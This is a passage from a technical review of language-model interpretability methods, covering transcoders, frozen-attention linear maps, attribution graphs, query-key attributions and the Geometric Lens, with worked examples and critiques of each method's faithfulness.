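Of these features, 63 closely match neurons and 24 match them only weakly. Removing the 24 alone had no noticeable effect, so the team considers them artefacts of training. But accuracy was 75.2% when only the 63 were removed and 30.6% when all 87 were. The 24 features therefore seem to support addition when the others are missing. Similarly, no single neuron in Shilov and colleagues' group of six was necessary by itself.

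### Pruned neurons as a stand-in

The block's own neurons can also serve as a sparse replacement for it. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest few dozen neuron activations in each layer for each token and set the rest to zero. Pruning alone works badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the output error was larger than the output's variance. They then trained one matrix per layer to correct the pruned output.

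With this correction, the models' predictions stayed closer to the originals, as measured by KL divergence, than they did with transcoders, but reconstruction was still substantially worse. Adding more trained terms improved reconstruction but not the predictions, which suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

A worse reconstruction can give better predictions. Suppose the block returns (1, 3) and the later layers use only the first number. A replacement that returns (1, 0) has a squared error of 9 but leaves the prediction unchanged, while one that returns (0.5, 3) has a squared error of 0.25 but changes the prediction.

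The comparison favours the neurons, though, because the team trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, which the standard transcoder loss does not include. A fairer test would give transcoders the same correction. The results still show that reconstruction is a poor substitute for measuring predictions.

### What learned features still offer

Neurons are easiest to interpret when they are strongly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten text excerpts for each of two neurons, or for each of two transcoder features, and asked which of the two another excerpt belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with features when the excerpts came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range of activations.

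Transcoder features have a clear advantage over single neurons for narrow concepts, but not for general ones. On 113 general classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or a programming language, the best single neuron had a higher average AUC than the best single feature in all eight models tested. Features did better on the tasks about two-word phrases, so the team tested 1,500 phrases such as "social security" and checked whether the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron or feature contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of phrases with transcoder features and for none with neurons.

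Eight neurons together could still detect the phrases almost perfectly, so the block's neurons contain the information, but no single neuron is dedicated to it. The training method again made a large difference. For Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder found a matching feature for only 2.6% of phrases, compared with 21.7% for a transcoder trained to work at several widths.

Another example shows what a transcoder can gain by combining neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red" and "teddy". Together they identify the colour, although each is ambiguous alone. One transcoder had two features whose strongest activating examples contained only the word "red". One feature's decoder has a cosine similarity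 of 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons' decoders, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron.

In an ordinary model, nobody knows whether the block itself uses such a combination as a unit. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided this problem by training a small language model whose feed-forward blocks are sparse by design. The model was trained on children's stories, and each block has 8,192 ReLU neurons, at most eight of which are active for each token. They then trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one block, and gave each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

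The transcoder left 1% of the variance in the block's output unexplained. On average, the transcoder decoder closest to each true neuron had a cosine similarity of 0.709 with that neuron's value vector. The sparse autoencoder left 3.8% of the variance unexplained, and its average similarity was 0.465. Transcoders therefore recover real parts of a block much better than sparse autoencoders, but even a nearly perfect reconstruction did not guarantee exact recovery.

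Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense block to imitate the sparse one, and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. This is the best argument for learned features, because if ordinary language models compress many specialised units into fewer neurons in the same way, reading neurons one by one can't separate those units. But this dense block was trained to imitate a sparse one, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models contain such units.

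Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object to transcoders for a different reason. A transcoder has its own weights, so an explanation based on it is hard to relate to the weights the model uses. Their method instead splits the model's weight matrices into simple parts that add up to the originals. For each input, it looks for a small set of parts that reproduces the output no matter which of the others are removed. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method also splits the attention matrices, which a transcoder leaves untouched, and some of the resulting parts span several heads.

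## Freezing attention to trace one prompt

A transcoder replaces the feed-forward block and leaves attention unchanged. To trace a prediction through several layers back to the words of the prompt, researchers also need a simple description of the attention heads in between. They usually get one by freezing every attention pattern at its values on that prompt.

### What freezing keeps and what it drops

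With constant weights, a head's output at position t,

hₜ = Σⱼ aₜⱼ V xⱼ

is a linear function of the vectors xⱼ. If the normalisation divisors are constant too, it is linear in the residual stream. In the real model, the weights depend on the same vectors, so a small change δ in the input has two effects:

δhₜ = Σⱼ aₜⱼ V δxⱼ + Σⱼ δaₜⱼ V xⱼ

The first sum is the change in what the head moves between positions, and the second is the change in which positions it attends to. Freezing attention keeps the first sum and sets the second to zero.

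The two-position head that does the same calculation as a SiLU neuron shows what this costs. Its scores and its values are both x and 0, so its output is

f(x) = x · logistic(x)

At x = 2, the first position has a weight of 0.881 and the output is 1.76. Freezing the weight gives the line 0.881x. The true slope is 1.091, because raising x increases both the value and the weight on it.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
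|---|---|---|---|
| True output | 0.73 | 1.76 | 2.86 |
| Attention frozen at x = 2 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 2.64 |
| Tangent at x = 2 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 2.85 |

The frozen line is exact at x = 2 and wrong on both sides. The frozen slope can be too small, and it can even have the wrong sign. At x = −2, it is 0.119, while the true slope is −0.091.

If x affects only the score, the frozen head's output does not depend on x. With fixed values of 1 and 0, the unfrozen output is logistic(x), which has a slope of 0.105 at x = 2, but freezing attention makes the slope zero. An analysis that freezes attention therefore leaves out any effect a feature has by redirecting attention.

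The frozen map needs no added constant. Multiplying the frozen slope by the input gives the correct output, 0.881 × 2 = 1.76. The true slope gives 1.091 × 2 = 2.18, so the tangent line needs a constant of −0.42 to reach the same value.

### One linear map for one prompt

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, used this property to turn whole language models into linear maps. Besides the attention patterns, he froze the normalisation divisors and one factor of each gated neuron. In the SwiGLU block W₂(SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux), for example, SiLU(Gx) becomes a constant vector and only Ux still varies. The linear layers in these models have no biases, so every frozen step is a matrix without an added constant, and the model becomes

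y = Σᵢ Jᵢ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, Jᵢ is a matrix for that token, and y is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. Computing all the matrices for an eight-token prompt took about ten seconds.

Golden tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B. The matrices reproduced y with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian, with nothing frozen, did not come close to reproducing the output, because it also includes how the terms that would otherwise be frozen change with the input.

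The tiny error confirms that the algebra and the code are right, but it doesn't show how the model works. For any nonzero input x and any output y, even a random one, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² turns x into y exactly. Golden's matrices are more informative than this one only because they contain the model's weights and its actual attention patterns, gates and divisors.

To interpret the matrices, Golden split each one with a singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix as a sum of terms ordered by strength. Each term maps one input direction to one output direction. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions corresponded to tokens such as "most" and "first", and the strongest input directions to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some tokens with no clear connection to the prompt. When he repeated this for the layers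 of Qwen 3 14B, which predicts "only", the early layers gave unintelligible tokens. Words about bridges, exits and highways were clear by layer 25, and "only" became prominent later.

A few directions dominate each matrix. Golden measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the directions' squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. Strengths of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 102/100, or 1.02. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

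This makes the decoded words less surprising. The matrices' outputs have to add up to a vector that predicts "most", so if each matrix has only one or two strong output directions, some of these must point towards likely next words. The input directions are better evidence about the model, since nothing forces them to match words in the prompt.

Golden also tried using the matrices for steering. He computed them at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied them to the embeddings of a different prompt, and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and Gemma 3 12B came up with a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Golden considers this evidence that the matrices capture meaning. These are three pilot examples, with no comparison to ordinary steering. Ordinary steering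 adds a fixed vector, and a matrix with one dominant output direction would do much the same thing, because its output points roughly the same way for most inputs.

### Why an exact match says little about other prompts

The matrices still pushed the model towards bridges when applied to a sentence about a painting. They describe the prompt they came from and may not describe others.

An exact map of a ReLU block at one input also holds throughout that input's linear region, but Golden's map has no such region. Replacing "Marin" with "Oakland" changes the attention patterns, gates and divisors in every layer, which results in a new set of matrices. Matching the output at one point also doesn't show that a map has the right slope, because many lines pass through that point. For example, 0.881x and 1.091x − 0.42 both give 1.76 at x = 2.

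*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), the title of an earlier version of the work, suggests that the map holds nearby. The later version instead calls the models "pointwise" linear. Both versions warn that the matrices would be extremely different a short distance away. Golden adds that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are tokens and nobody needs to know what happens between two embeddings. But an explanation of a prediction should also show what would have happened with a different word, and swapping words is a large jump between embeddings.

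A better test is to change something inside the model and compare the response with the linear map's prediction. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) does this for GPT-2 Large. A 32-dimensional linear model reproduces almost perfectly how adding a vector at each layer shifts the final output. This result also applies to only one context at a time, but unlike a low reconstruction error, it was not guaranteed.

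### Building an attribution graph

Golden's matrices combine every step between the prompt and the output, while attribution graphs also freeze attention but keep the intermediate steps visible. Ge and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that, for a given input, transcoders and the OV circuits of attention heads together form a strictly linear graph. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed this into a general method and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

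"Circuit Tracing" first trains a cross-layer transcoder, with up to 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku, and replaces all the feed-forward blocks with it. Attention still runs normally in this replacement model.

For a single prompt, they then built a "local" version that matches the original model exactly. They froze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their original values, and added the difference between each block's true output and the transcoder's as a constant. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold at which each feature switches on.

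The graph has four kinds of nodes: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error constants, and the scores of likely next tokens. An edge from one feature to a later one is the first feature's activation times the sum of all linear routes between them. Each route either stays at the same position or moves through attention heads, and each head multiplies it by an attention weight and an OV matrix.

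Suppose a feature with an activation of 2 affects a later feature through two routes. The first route passes through one head with an attention weight of 0.5, and the fixed product of decoder, OV matrix and encoder is 3, so it contributes 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. The second passes through two heads with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 and has a fixed product of 5, so it contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 2. The edge between the two features is the sum of these contributions, 5. The sum of all the edges into a feature, plus any bias, is its value before the threshold. The edge of 5 doesn't show which heads carried the effect, or why their weights were 0.5 and 0.4.

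Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team pruned the graph. They took the absolute value of each edge, scaled the edges into each node to add up to 1, and measured each node's influence by summing the strengths of all its paths to the output. They kept the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence, which reduced the number of nodes about tenfold. They then grouped similar features by hand and labelled the groups.

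Ameisen and colleagues trace the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for their first letters, which lead to features for "DAG". "National" has almost no influence. They suspect that it matters mainly by shaping the attention patterns, and the graph leaves out such effects.

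### How faithful the graphs are

Ameisen and colleagues tested the full replacement model on prompts that the research model completes correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With attention running normally and no error constants, the replacement predicted the same next token as the research model in about half the cases. The local version always matches the research model, but only because the error constants correct it.

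Two scores measure how much a graph relies on these constants. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. In a representative graph, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they were 0.78 and 0.37. Neither score measures attention, so a graph without errors would score 1 on both and still not explain any attention patterns.

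The team also checked the graphs by switching off features one at a time in the original model, on 20 prompts, and measuring how much later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graphs was 0.72. In a broader test, they made identical changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

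In these experiments, they also held the original model's attention patterns fixed. This is a reasonable way to test whether the transcoder behaves like the feed-forward blocks, but it removes the same effects that the graph omits. A feature that acts mainly by redirecting attention would appear unimportant in both the graph and the test. With attention fixed, the direct edges are almost certain to pass, as the team acknowledges, so only effects that travel through several features are a real test.

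The graphs work well when the interesting step happens at one position. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used them to study Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. The largest model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the smallest always chose "a".

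In the graph for the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are already active at "is", where they activate features that promote "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. The planned word and the choice of article are represented at the same position, so the feed-forward features can explain how the plan leads to the article. Attention still had to bring the information about financial records to that position.

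### Aunt Sally and the multiple-choice question

On other prompts, the attention pattern itself needs explaining. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" directly to the output. These edges correctly identify the source of the word, but they don't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad". Ameisen and colleagues note that earlier methods could answer this question for small attention-only models, so the graph is a step backwards in this respect.

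The graph for a multiple-choice question has the same problem. The question is what year the Second World War ended, and the options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". In the graph, features on and just after the letter B lead to the output "B", but nothing shows how the model picked 1945.

If the attention weights come from a run in which the model has already selected B, freezing them builds that selection into the graph. The graph traces how the letter reached the output, but not how the model selected it. A perfect transcoder would not recover that step, because the selection does not happen in the feed-forward blocks at that position.

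In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) conclude that attribution graphs are useless for many prompts because they don't explain the attention scores. They fixed this by adding that explanation to the graphs.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so it is linear in each when the other stays fixed. Suppose a sparse autoencoder describes every residual vector as a sum of features, where feature i has activation fᵢ and direction dᵢ. Substituting these sums into the score gives

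xₜᵀ M xⱼ = Σᵢ Σₖ fᵢ(xₜ) fₖ(xⱼ) (dᵢᵀ M dₖ) + terms for biases and errors

Each term pairs a feature at the query position with one at the key position. The number dᵢᵀ M dₖ is a product of weights, as dᵢ·e was for two transcoder features. In models with rotary position encodings, it also depends on the distance between the positions. If the model normalises before the query and key matrices, the divisor is again held constant. Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown of the score a QK attribution.

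They give an example with a longer name. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The relevant heads attend from the second "Mary" to "Sue" for two separate reasons. A "Mary" feature on the query side matches a feature for "token after Mary" on the key side, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other. With invented numbers, the calculation could look like this:

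| Query feature (activation) | Key: token after "Mary" (1.5) | Key: name of aunt or uncle (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| Name of aunt or uncle (1) | 1 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 | 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |

These four terms add up to a score of 4.95, and the two large ones account for 4.6 of it. The actual heads also had other terms, including a general tendency to attend to names.

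To connect the scores to the graph, the team needed to know which heads carry each edge. This is difficult with transcoders because the features at the two ends may be many layers apart. If each layer has 12 heads and can also be skipped, there are 13⁵, or 371,293, possible sequences of heads across five layers, even before counting the positions they could pass through. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers. Several heads can then contribute to an edge in parallel, but never in sequence, and each head's share is a single product of activations, weights and its attention weight.

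### What the interventions on attention revealed

Kamath and colleagues found that attention works in two steps on the Aunt Sally prompt. First, some heads attend from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it, because a first-name feature in the query matches a feature in the key for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". These heads record at the position of "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". Later heads then attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt. Their queries match names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular.

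To test the second step, the team scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the chosen heads computed their keys, so what the heads would copy from "Sally" stayed the same. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". The team could not have predicted this from a frozen graph, in which changing the keys has no effect.

The experiment required changing between about 3% and 10% of the model's heads. When the team froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads begin to do so. If so, attention can compensate for an intervention, and freezing it hides this too. The account also leaves out position. If a prompt mentions several aunts, the heads that link names to titles would need to find the title immediately before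 the name, and the feature pairs do not explain how.

In the multiple-choice question, the heads that carry the answer attend to positions with a "correct answer" feature. They generally tend to do this, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The team weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and injected them into A or C, again only on the key side, and the results supported this mechanism. The model's choice thus depends on a label attached to an answer's content, and attention uses that label to find the letter.

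QK attributions traced the answer back one step, but the graph still did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features received input from features for 1945 and for the end of the Second World War, but error terms obscured most of the input from other positions.

In another example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The attention score itself seems to carry out the comparison. One set of heads attended strongly from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they did not. Yellow and banana features raised the scores of the first set and lowered those of the second, while red and banana features did the reverse. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence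 of this.

Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Later features in the feed-forward blocks or residual stream can record that a statement is plausible, but in these prompts a query-key product had already done much of the checking. Freezing the attention patterns would make the result of that check a constant.

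### What the repair does not explain

A QK attribution splits one attention score into terms, but the model uses the attention weight, which softmax computes from all the scores. In the multiple-choice question, a higher score for A would therefore reduce B's weight even if no term in B's score changed.

The largest term in an attention score may have no effect on the attention weights. If a query feature adds 3 to the score at every position, it ranks near the top of the list everywhere, but softmax gives the same weights as before because they depend only on how the scores differ between positions. Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the comparisons that determine where a head attends.

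The repair also makes the steps through the feed-forward blocks nonlinear, whereas they were linear in the original graphs. Transcoder features connect through fixed weights, but the residual-stream features in the new graphs connect through the original feed-forward blocks. The team has to use derivatives for these connections, so they may apply only to the prompt at hand. They chose this method because the alternatives accumulated larger reconstruction errors from layer to layer. In exchange, the new graphs explain much of the attention scores, while the original graphs left the attention patterns unexplained.

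### Newer tools for explaining attention

Feature circuits that came before QK attributions generally treated attention as a constant, as *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out. Replacing attention with something as readable as a transcoder has proved difficult. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary report from Anthropic, describes a multi-token transcoder whose features can move between positions, each according to its own fixed mixture of the attention patterns in a layer. When every feature was restricted to a single head, the transcoder typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This suggests that heads share tasks, so studying one head at a time may miss some of those tasks.

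Multi-token transcoders reuse the model's own attention patterns, so they cannot explain those patterns. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried to rebuild the patterns from matched pairs of query and key features, with one number per feature on each side. About a thousand features related to induction produced nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more barely improved it. They struggled to get the error below a quarter of the patterns' variance while keeping the features sparse. They suspect that a reasonable number of such simple pairs may not be enough to capture the patterns.

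In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an interactive tool for studying how individual attention heads behave across many texts. The tool combines attention patterns from a large dataset with QK attributions. They re-examined a head that selects the answer in multiple-choice questions and found no such questions among the texts that activated it most. The head also works in dialogues and sentiment classification, and in every case they examined, it copies content that the model has marked as relevant. The earlier explanation, based on one prompt, had described a special case of this behavior.

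Explaining single examples also does not always reveal the rule behind them. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second to the first. The attributions pair a feature for "1" with one for the three digits, which suggests that the head does this for every such year. When Luger and colleagues tried all the years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had indicated.

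Another head attends to places that do not belong together. The team wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, although one is in another country. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. Countries and their own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17 in the residual stream, but the head's query and key matrices reverse the sign, giving −0.47 between queries and keys.

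The same head behaved strangely in a text about a trip to Zambia, where it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a". The strongest pair in the QK attribution was a feature for Ivory Coast and a feature for Zambia. The Zambia feature was present at "a" because an earlier head had attended from there to the name of a Zambian charity and written the feature at "a". When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Explaining the later head's attention required tracing what the earlier head had written, which could not be learned from a recording of the later head's weights.

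*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML 2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into a few small, interpretable subspaces, such as ones for categories of meaning or for which items in a text belong together. An attention score is high when a query and a key align in one of these subspaces. This describes the match between two positions in fewer terms than a list of feature pairs does, but it too explains only the scores.

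Competition between positions remains the hardest part to see. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score. B's score, and so its QK attribution, would be the same whether or not A is present. The researchers have so far studied only one pair of positions at a time and do not know how often heads use such rules.

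## Cutting attention between tokens to label hidden states

Attribution graphs keep the links between tokens at their recorded strengths, so each graph applies to one prompt. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, cut the links instead, which leaves a network that is the same for every prompt. They use this network to assign a word to any hidden state. They claim that their method, the Geometric Lens, reads out "the exact concept a hidden vector encodes at any layer".

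### A transformer with a single token

When a prompt has only one token, each attention head has only one score. The softmax of a single score s is exp(s)/exp(s) = 1, so the token gives itself all the weight, whatever its query and key are. Let V stand for the sum of the OV matrices of all heads in a layer, which Ma and Wolfinger write as W_V W_O. Without normalisation, the layer computes

m = x + Vx

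x′ = m + F(m)

The first line multiplies x by the fixed matrix I + V, and the second is piecewise linear if F is a ReLU block. A composition of piecewise-linear functions is piecewise linear, so the network is piecewise linear from the embedding to the next-token scores. Rotary position encodings don't change this, because they act only on queries and keys.

For example, if V is the identity matrix, attention doubles x. In the block that computes XOR, the boundary where the third neuron switches on then moves from the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 to x₁ + x₂ = 1/2, but stays straight.

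The theorem is useful because a hidden state from a longer prompt can enter the same network at any layer. If the theorem applied only to one-token prompts, it would be of little use, since there are only as many of these as tokens in the vocabulary.

### Normalisation and smooth activations

The theorem's equations contain no normalisation. In a remark after the proof, Ma and Wolfinger acknowledge that RMSNorm is not affine, but argue that it only rescales vectors and so leaves them in the same regions. Rescaling doesn't turn a neuron on or off if the neuron has no bias. But each block computes its output from the normalised vector and adds it to the original vector, which bends the boundaries of later neurons.

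In a residual stream of two numbers where the first row of V is (0, −1/√2), attention with RMSNorm changes the first entry from x₁ to x₁ − x₂/‖x‖. A feed-forward neuron that reads this entry switches on or off where x₁‖x‖ = x₂. This boundary is a curve through (0.28, 0.08), (0.6, 0.45) and (0.8, 1.07), and its average slope rises from 1.2 between the first two points to 3.1 between the last two. The theorem therefore describes a model without normalisation, or one whose normalisation divisors are held fixed. Ma acknowledges that this picture sets normalisation aside in *Is there even a ground-truth for LLMs’ internal representations?*, an essay that introduces the work.

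None of the models Ma and Wolfinger tested with the lens uses ReLU either. They propose replacing each smooth activation with a small ReLU network that stays close to it. A classical theorem guarantees that such replacements exist and can keep the error on a given dataset below any chosen ε. Ma and Wolfinger don't build the replacements or count the resulting regions.

The number of regions depends on ε. For GELU, 80 equal straight pieces between −4 and 4 keep the error below 0.001, and an error 100 times smaller takes ten times as many pieces. The regions shrink as the approximation improves, and two equally good approximations can have different regions, so the region that contains a given hidden state is not a property of the original model. The argument also covers only functions applied to one neuron at a time, which leaves out the multiplication in the gated blocks of Gemma and Llama.

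These gaps weaken the case for interpreting the lens's output as the label of a linear region. The lens is still usable because it runs the original model with its normalisation and activations intact.

### The displacement that attention adds

In a longer prompt, the token at position t gives some of its attention to other tokens. Ma and Wolfinger define the displacement Δ as the actual output of attention minus the output the token would get by attending only to itself. Since the weights add up to 1, the displacement from a single head is

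Δ = Σⱼ aₜⱼ V xⱼ − V xₜ = Σⱼ aₜⱼ V (xⱼ − xₜ)

With several heads, the displacements add up.

Suppose the token has the vector (1, 0), one earlier token has (0, 2), and V is the identity matrix. If the head gives the token itself a weight of 0.25 and the earlier token 0.75, its output is (0.25, 1.5). If the token attended only to itself, the output would be (1, 0), so the displacement is (−0.75, 1.5). Adding the head's output to the token's vector makes the residual stream (1.25, 1.5) instead of (2, 0). If these two entries were the final scores of tokens A and B, the displacement would have changed the prediction from A to B.

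The displacement Δ should be added after the fixed attention step, where (2, 0) + Δ gives (1.25, 1.5). Ma and Wolfinger's notation instead adds Δ to the incoming state before it enters the fixed network, which would apply V to Δ as well and give (0.5, 3). This slip doesn't affect the lens, which sets Δ to zero.

Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as the set of final vectors for which a particular token scores highest. These sets are the cells of a power diagram. They treat a union of cells, such as those for "dog", "cat" and other pets, as a category, or higher-order concept. They label an earlier hidden state with the token it would lead to if the fixed network processed it to the end. The label stays the same from layer to layer as long as the displacements are zero, but a displacement can move the state into a region with a different label.

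In Ma's example, "is" leads to "a" on its own and to "Paris" at the end of "The capital of France is". The embedding of "is" and the fixed network are the same in both cases, so the displacements account for the entire difference.

### How the lens works

To use the Geometric Lens, a researcher runs the model normally on the full prompt up to some layer and takes the hidden state at one position. In every remaining layer, the researcher sets that position's attention weight on itself to 1 and its attention weights on all other positions to 0. The token with the highest score at the end is the label for the hidden state. That state still contains whatever attention brought in before the cut.

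The reading for a prompt's first token is the same at every layer because that token attends only to itself. Ma and Wolfinger present this result for the word "The" as confirmation of their account, but it follows from how the reading is constructed.

An older method, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix directly to the hidden state. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this as setting the output of every remaining layer to zero. The Geometric Lens sets only the displacements to zero and keeps the feed-forward blocks. This should help when intermediate layers represent information differently from the last one, a known problem for the logit lens. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, for example, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens's top token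 was often the input token in more than half the layers.

The Geometric Lens is closer to *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), which inserts a hidden state into a different prompt and lets the model continue from there. Inserting the state at the same layer of a one-token prompt gives exactly the Geometric Lens, because the state then has no other tokens to attend to. Ma and Wolfinger object that the results of Patchscopes depend on the choice of prompt, but they also choose a context for their own lens, an empty one.

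### Country capitals in Phi-2

Ma and Wolfinger compared the three methods on Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 32 layers, using 249 prompts of the form "The capital of [country] is". They represented each token a lens returned by its position along the direction in which the token embeddings vary most, then averaged these positions over the countries.

Patchscopes converged on the final answer around layer 18. The other two lenses reached it only in the last several layers, where the logit lens kept fluctuating and the Geometric Lens remained stable. This comparison measures stability rather than correctness. Also, unrelated tokens can have similar positions along a single direction.

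Phi-2's vocabulary has two tokens for Paris, one with a leading space and one without. For the prompt about France, the token with the space is correct. The Geometric Lens ranked the token without the space first between about layers 20 and 25, and then the correct token replaced it. Neither of the other lenses showed this switch. Ma and Wolfinger conclude that the model first retrieves the fact and then determines its grammatical form.

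Cutting attention could also cause the switch. The logit lens shows no such peak when applied to the same hidden states, so the peak depends on what the later layers do without context. If late attention heads help the model choose the version with the space, the other version would rank highest without them. Ma adds that the switch does not occur with every model and prompt.

Other experiments support the idea that the capital is available fairly late. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) studied three 32-layer models, including Llama 2 7B. In a question about the capital of Italy, they replaced the hidden state of "Italy" with that of "France". Replacements below roughly the top third of the layers changed the answer to "Paris". Replacements in higher layers had no effect, so the positions after "Italy" had already received the information needed for the answer.

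They also skipped the attention blocks from a chosen layer onward, which removes even a token's attention to itself. For capitals, this did little harm when the cut began in about the top 30% of layers. For sums such as "1+2=", Llemma 7B, a model trained for mathematics, fell to chance level wherever the cut began. A lens that cuts attention may therefore find a capital several layers before the end but miss an answer that the model is still computing from several tokens.

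### Recovering a fact from misleading context

Ma and Wolfinger's main quantitative test uses prompts that mislead the model. One prompt describes a fictional world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, and ends with "The Louvre Museum is located in the city of". The answer should still be Paris, but they report that models answer Marseille or Lyon more than 90% of the time.

They had GPT-5.5 write 100 such facts about each of three cities, Paris, London and Berlin, and put a misleading sentence before each fact. They then recorded the token each lens returned at layer 20. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the three cities.

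| Model | Normal output | Logit lens | Patchscopes | Geometric Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0% | 7% | 31% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 25% | 25% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 19% | 24% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 9% | 2% | 26% |

The Geometric Lens was best in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and city, and tied with Patchscopes in the other. But its accuracy ranged from 61% for London in Gemma-2-2B to 6% for London in Gemma-2-9B.

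The correct readings show that by layer 20 the hidden state already contains something from which the remaining layers can produce "Paris", because no information about the Louvre can reach the last position after the cut.

In each dataset, every correct answer is the same city, the capital of the country the misleading cities belong to. A lens could therefore score 100% on the Paris dataset by returning "Paris" whenever a prompt mentioned French cities. Adding facts about landmarks in Toulouse or Bordeaux would show whether the lens recovers the particular fact.

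The choice of layer also matters. Ma and Wolfinger describe their lens as free of hyperparameters, but they chose layer 20 based on what the lens had shown in Phi-2. That layer is 77% of the way through Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers and 48% of the way through Gemma-2-9B's 42. A fairer comparison would choose the best layer for each lens and model using a separate set of prompts.

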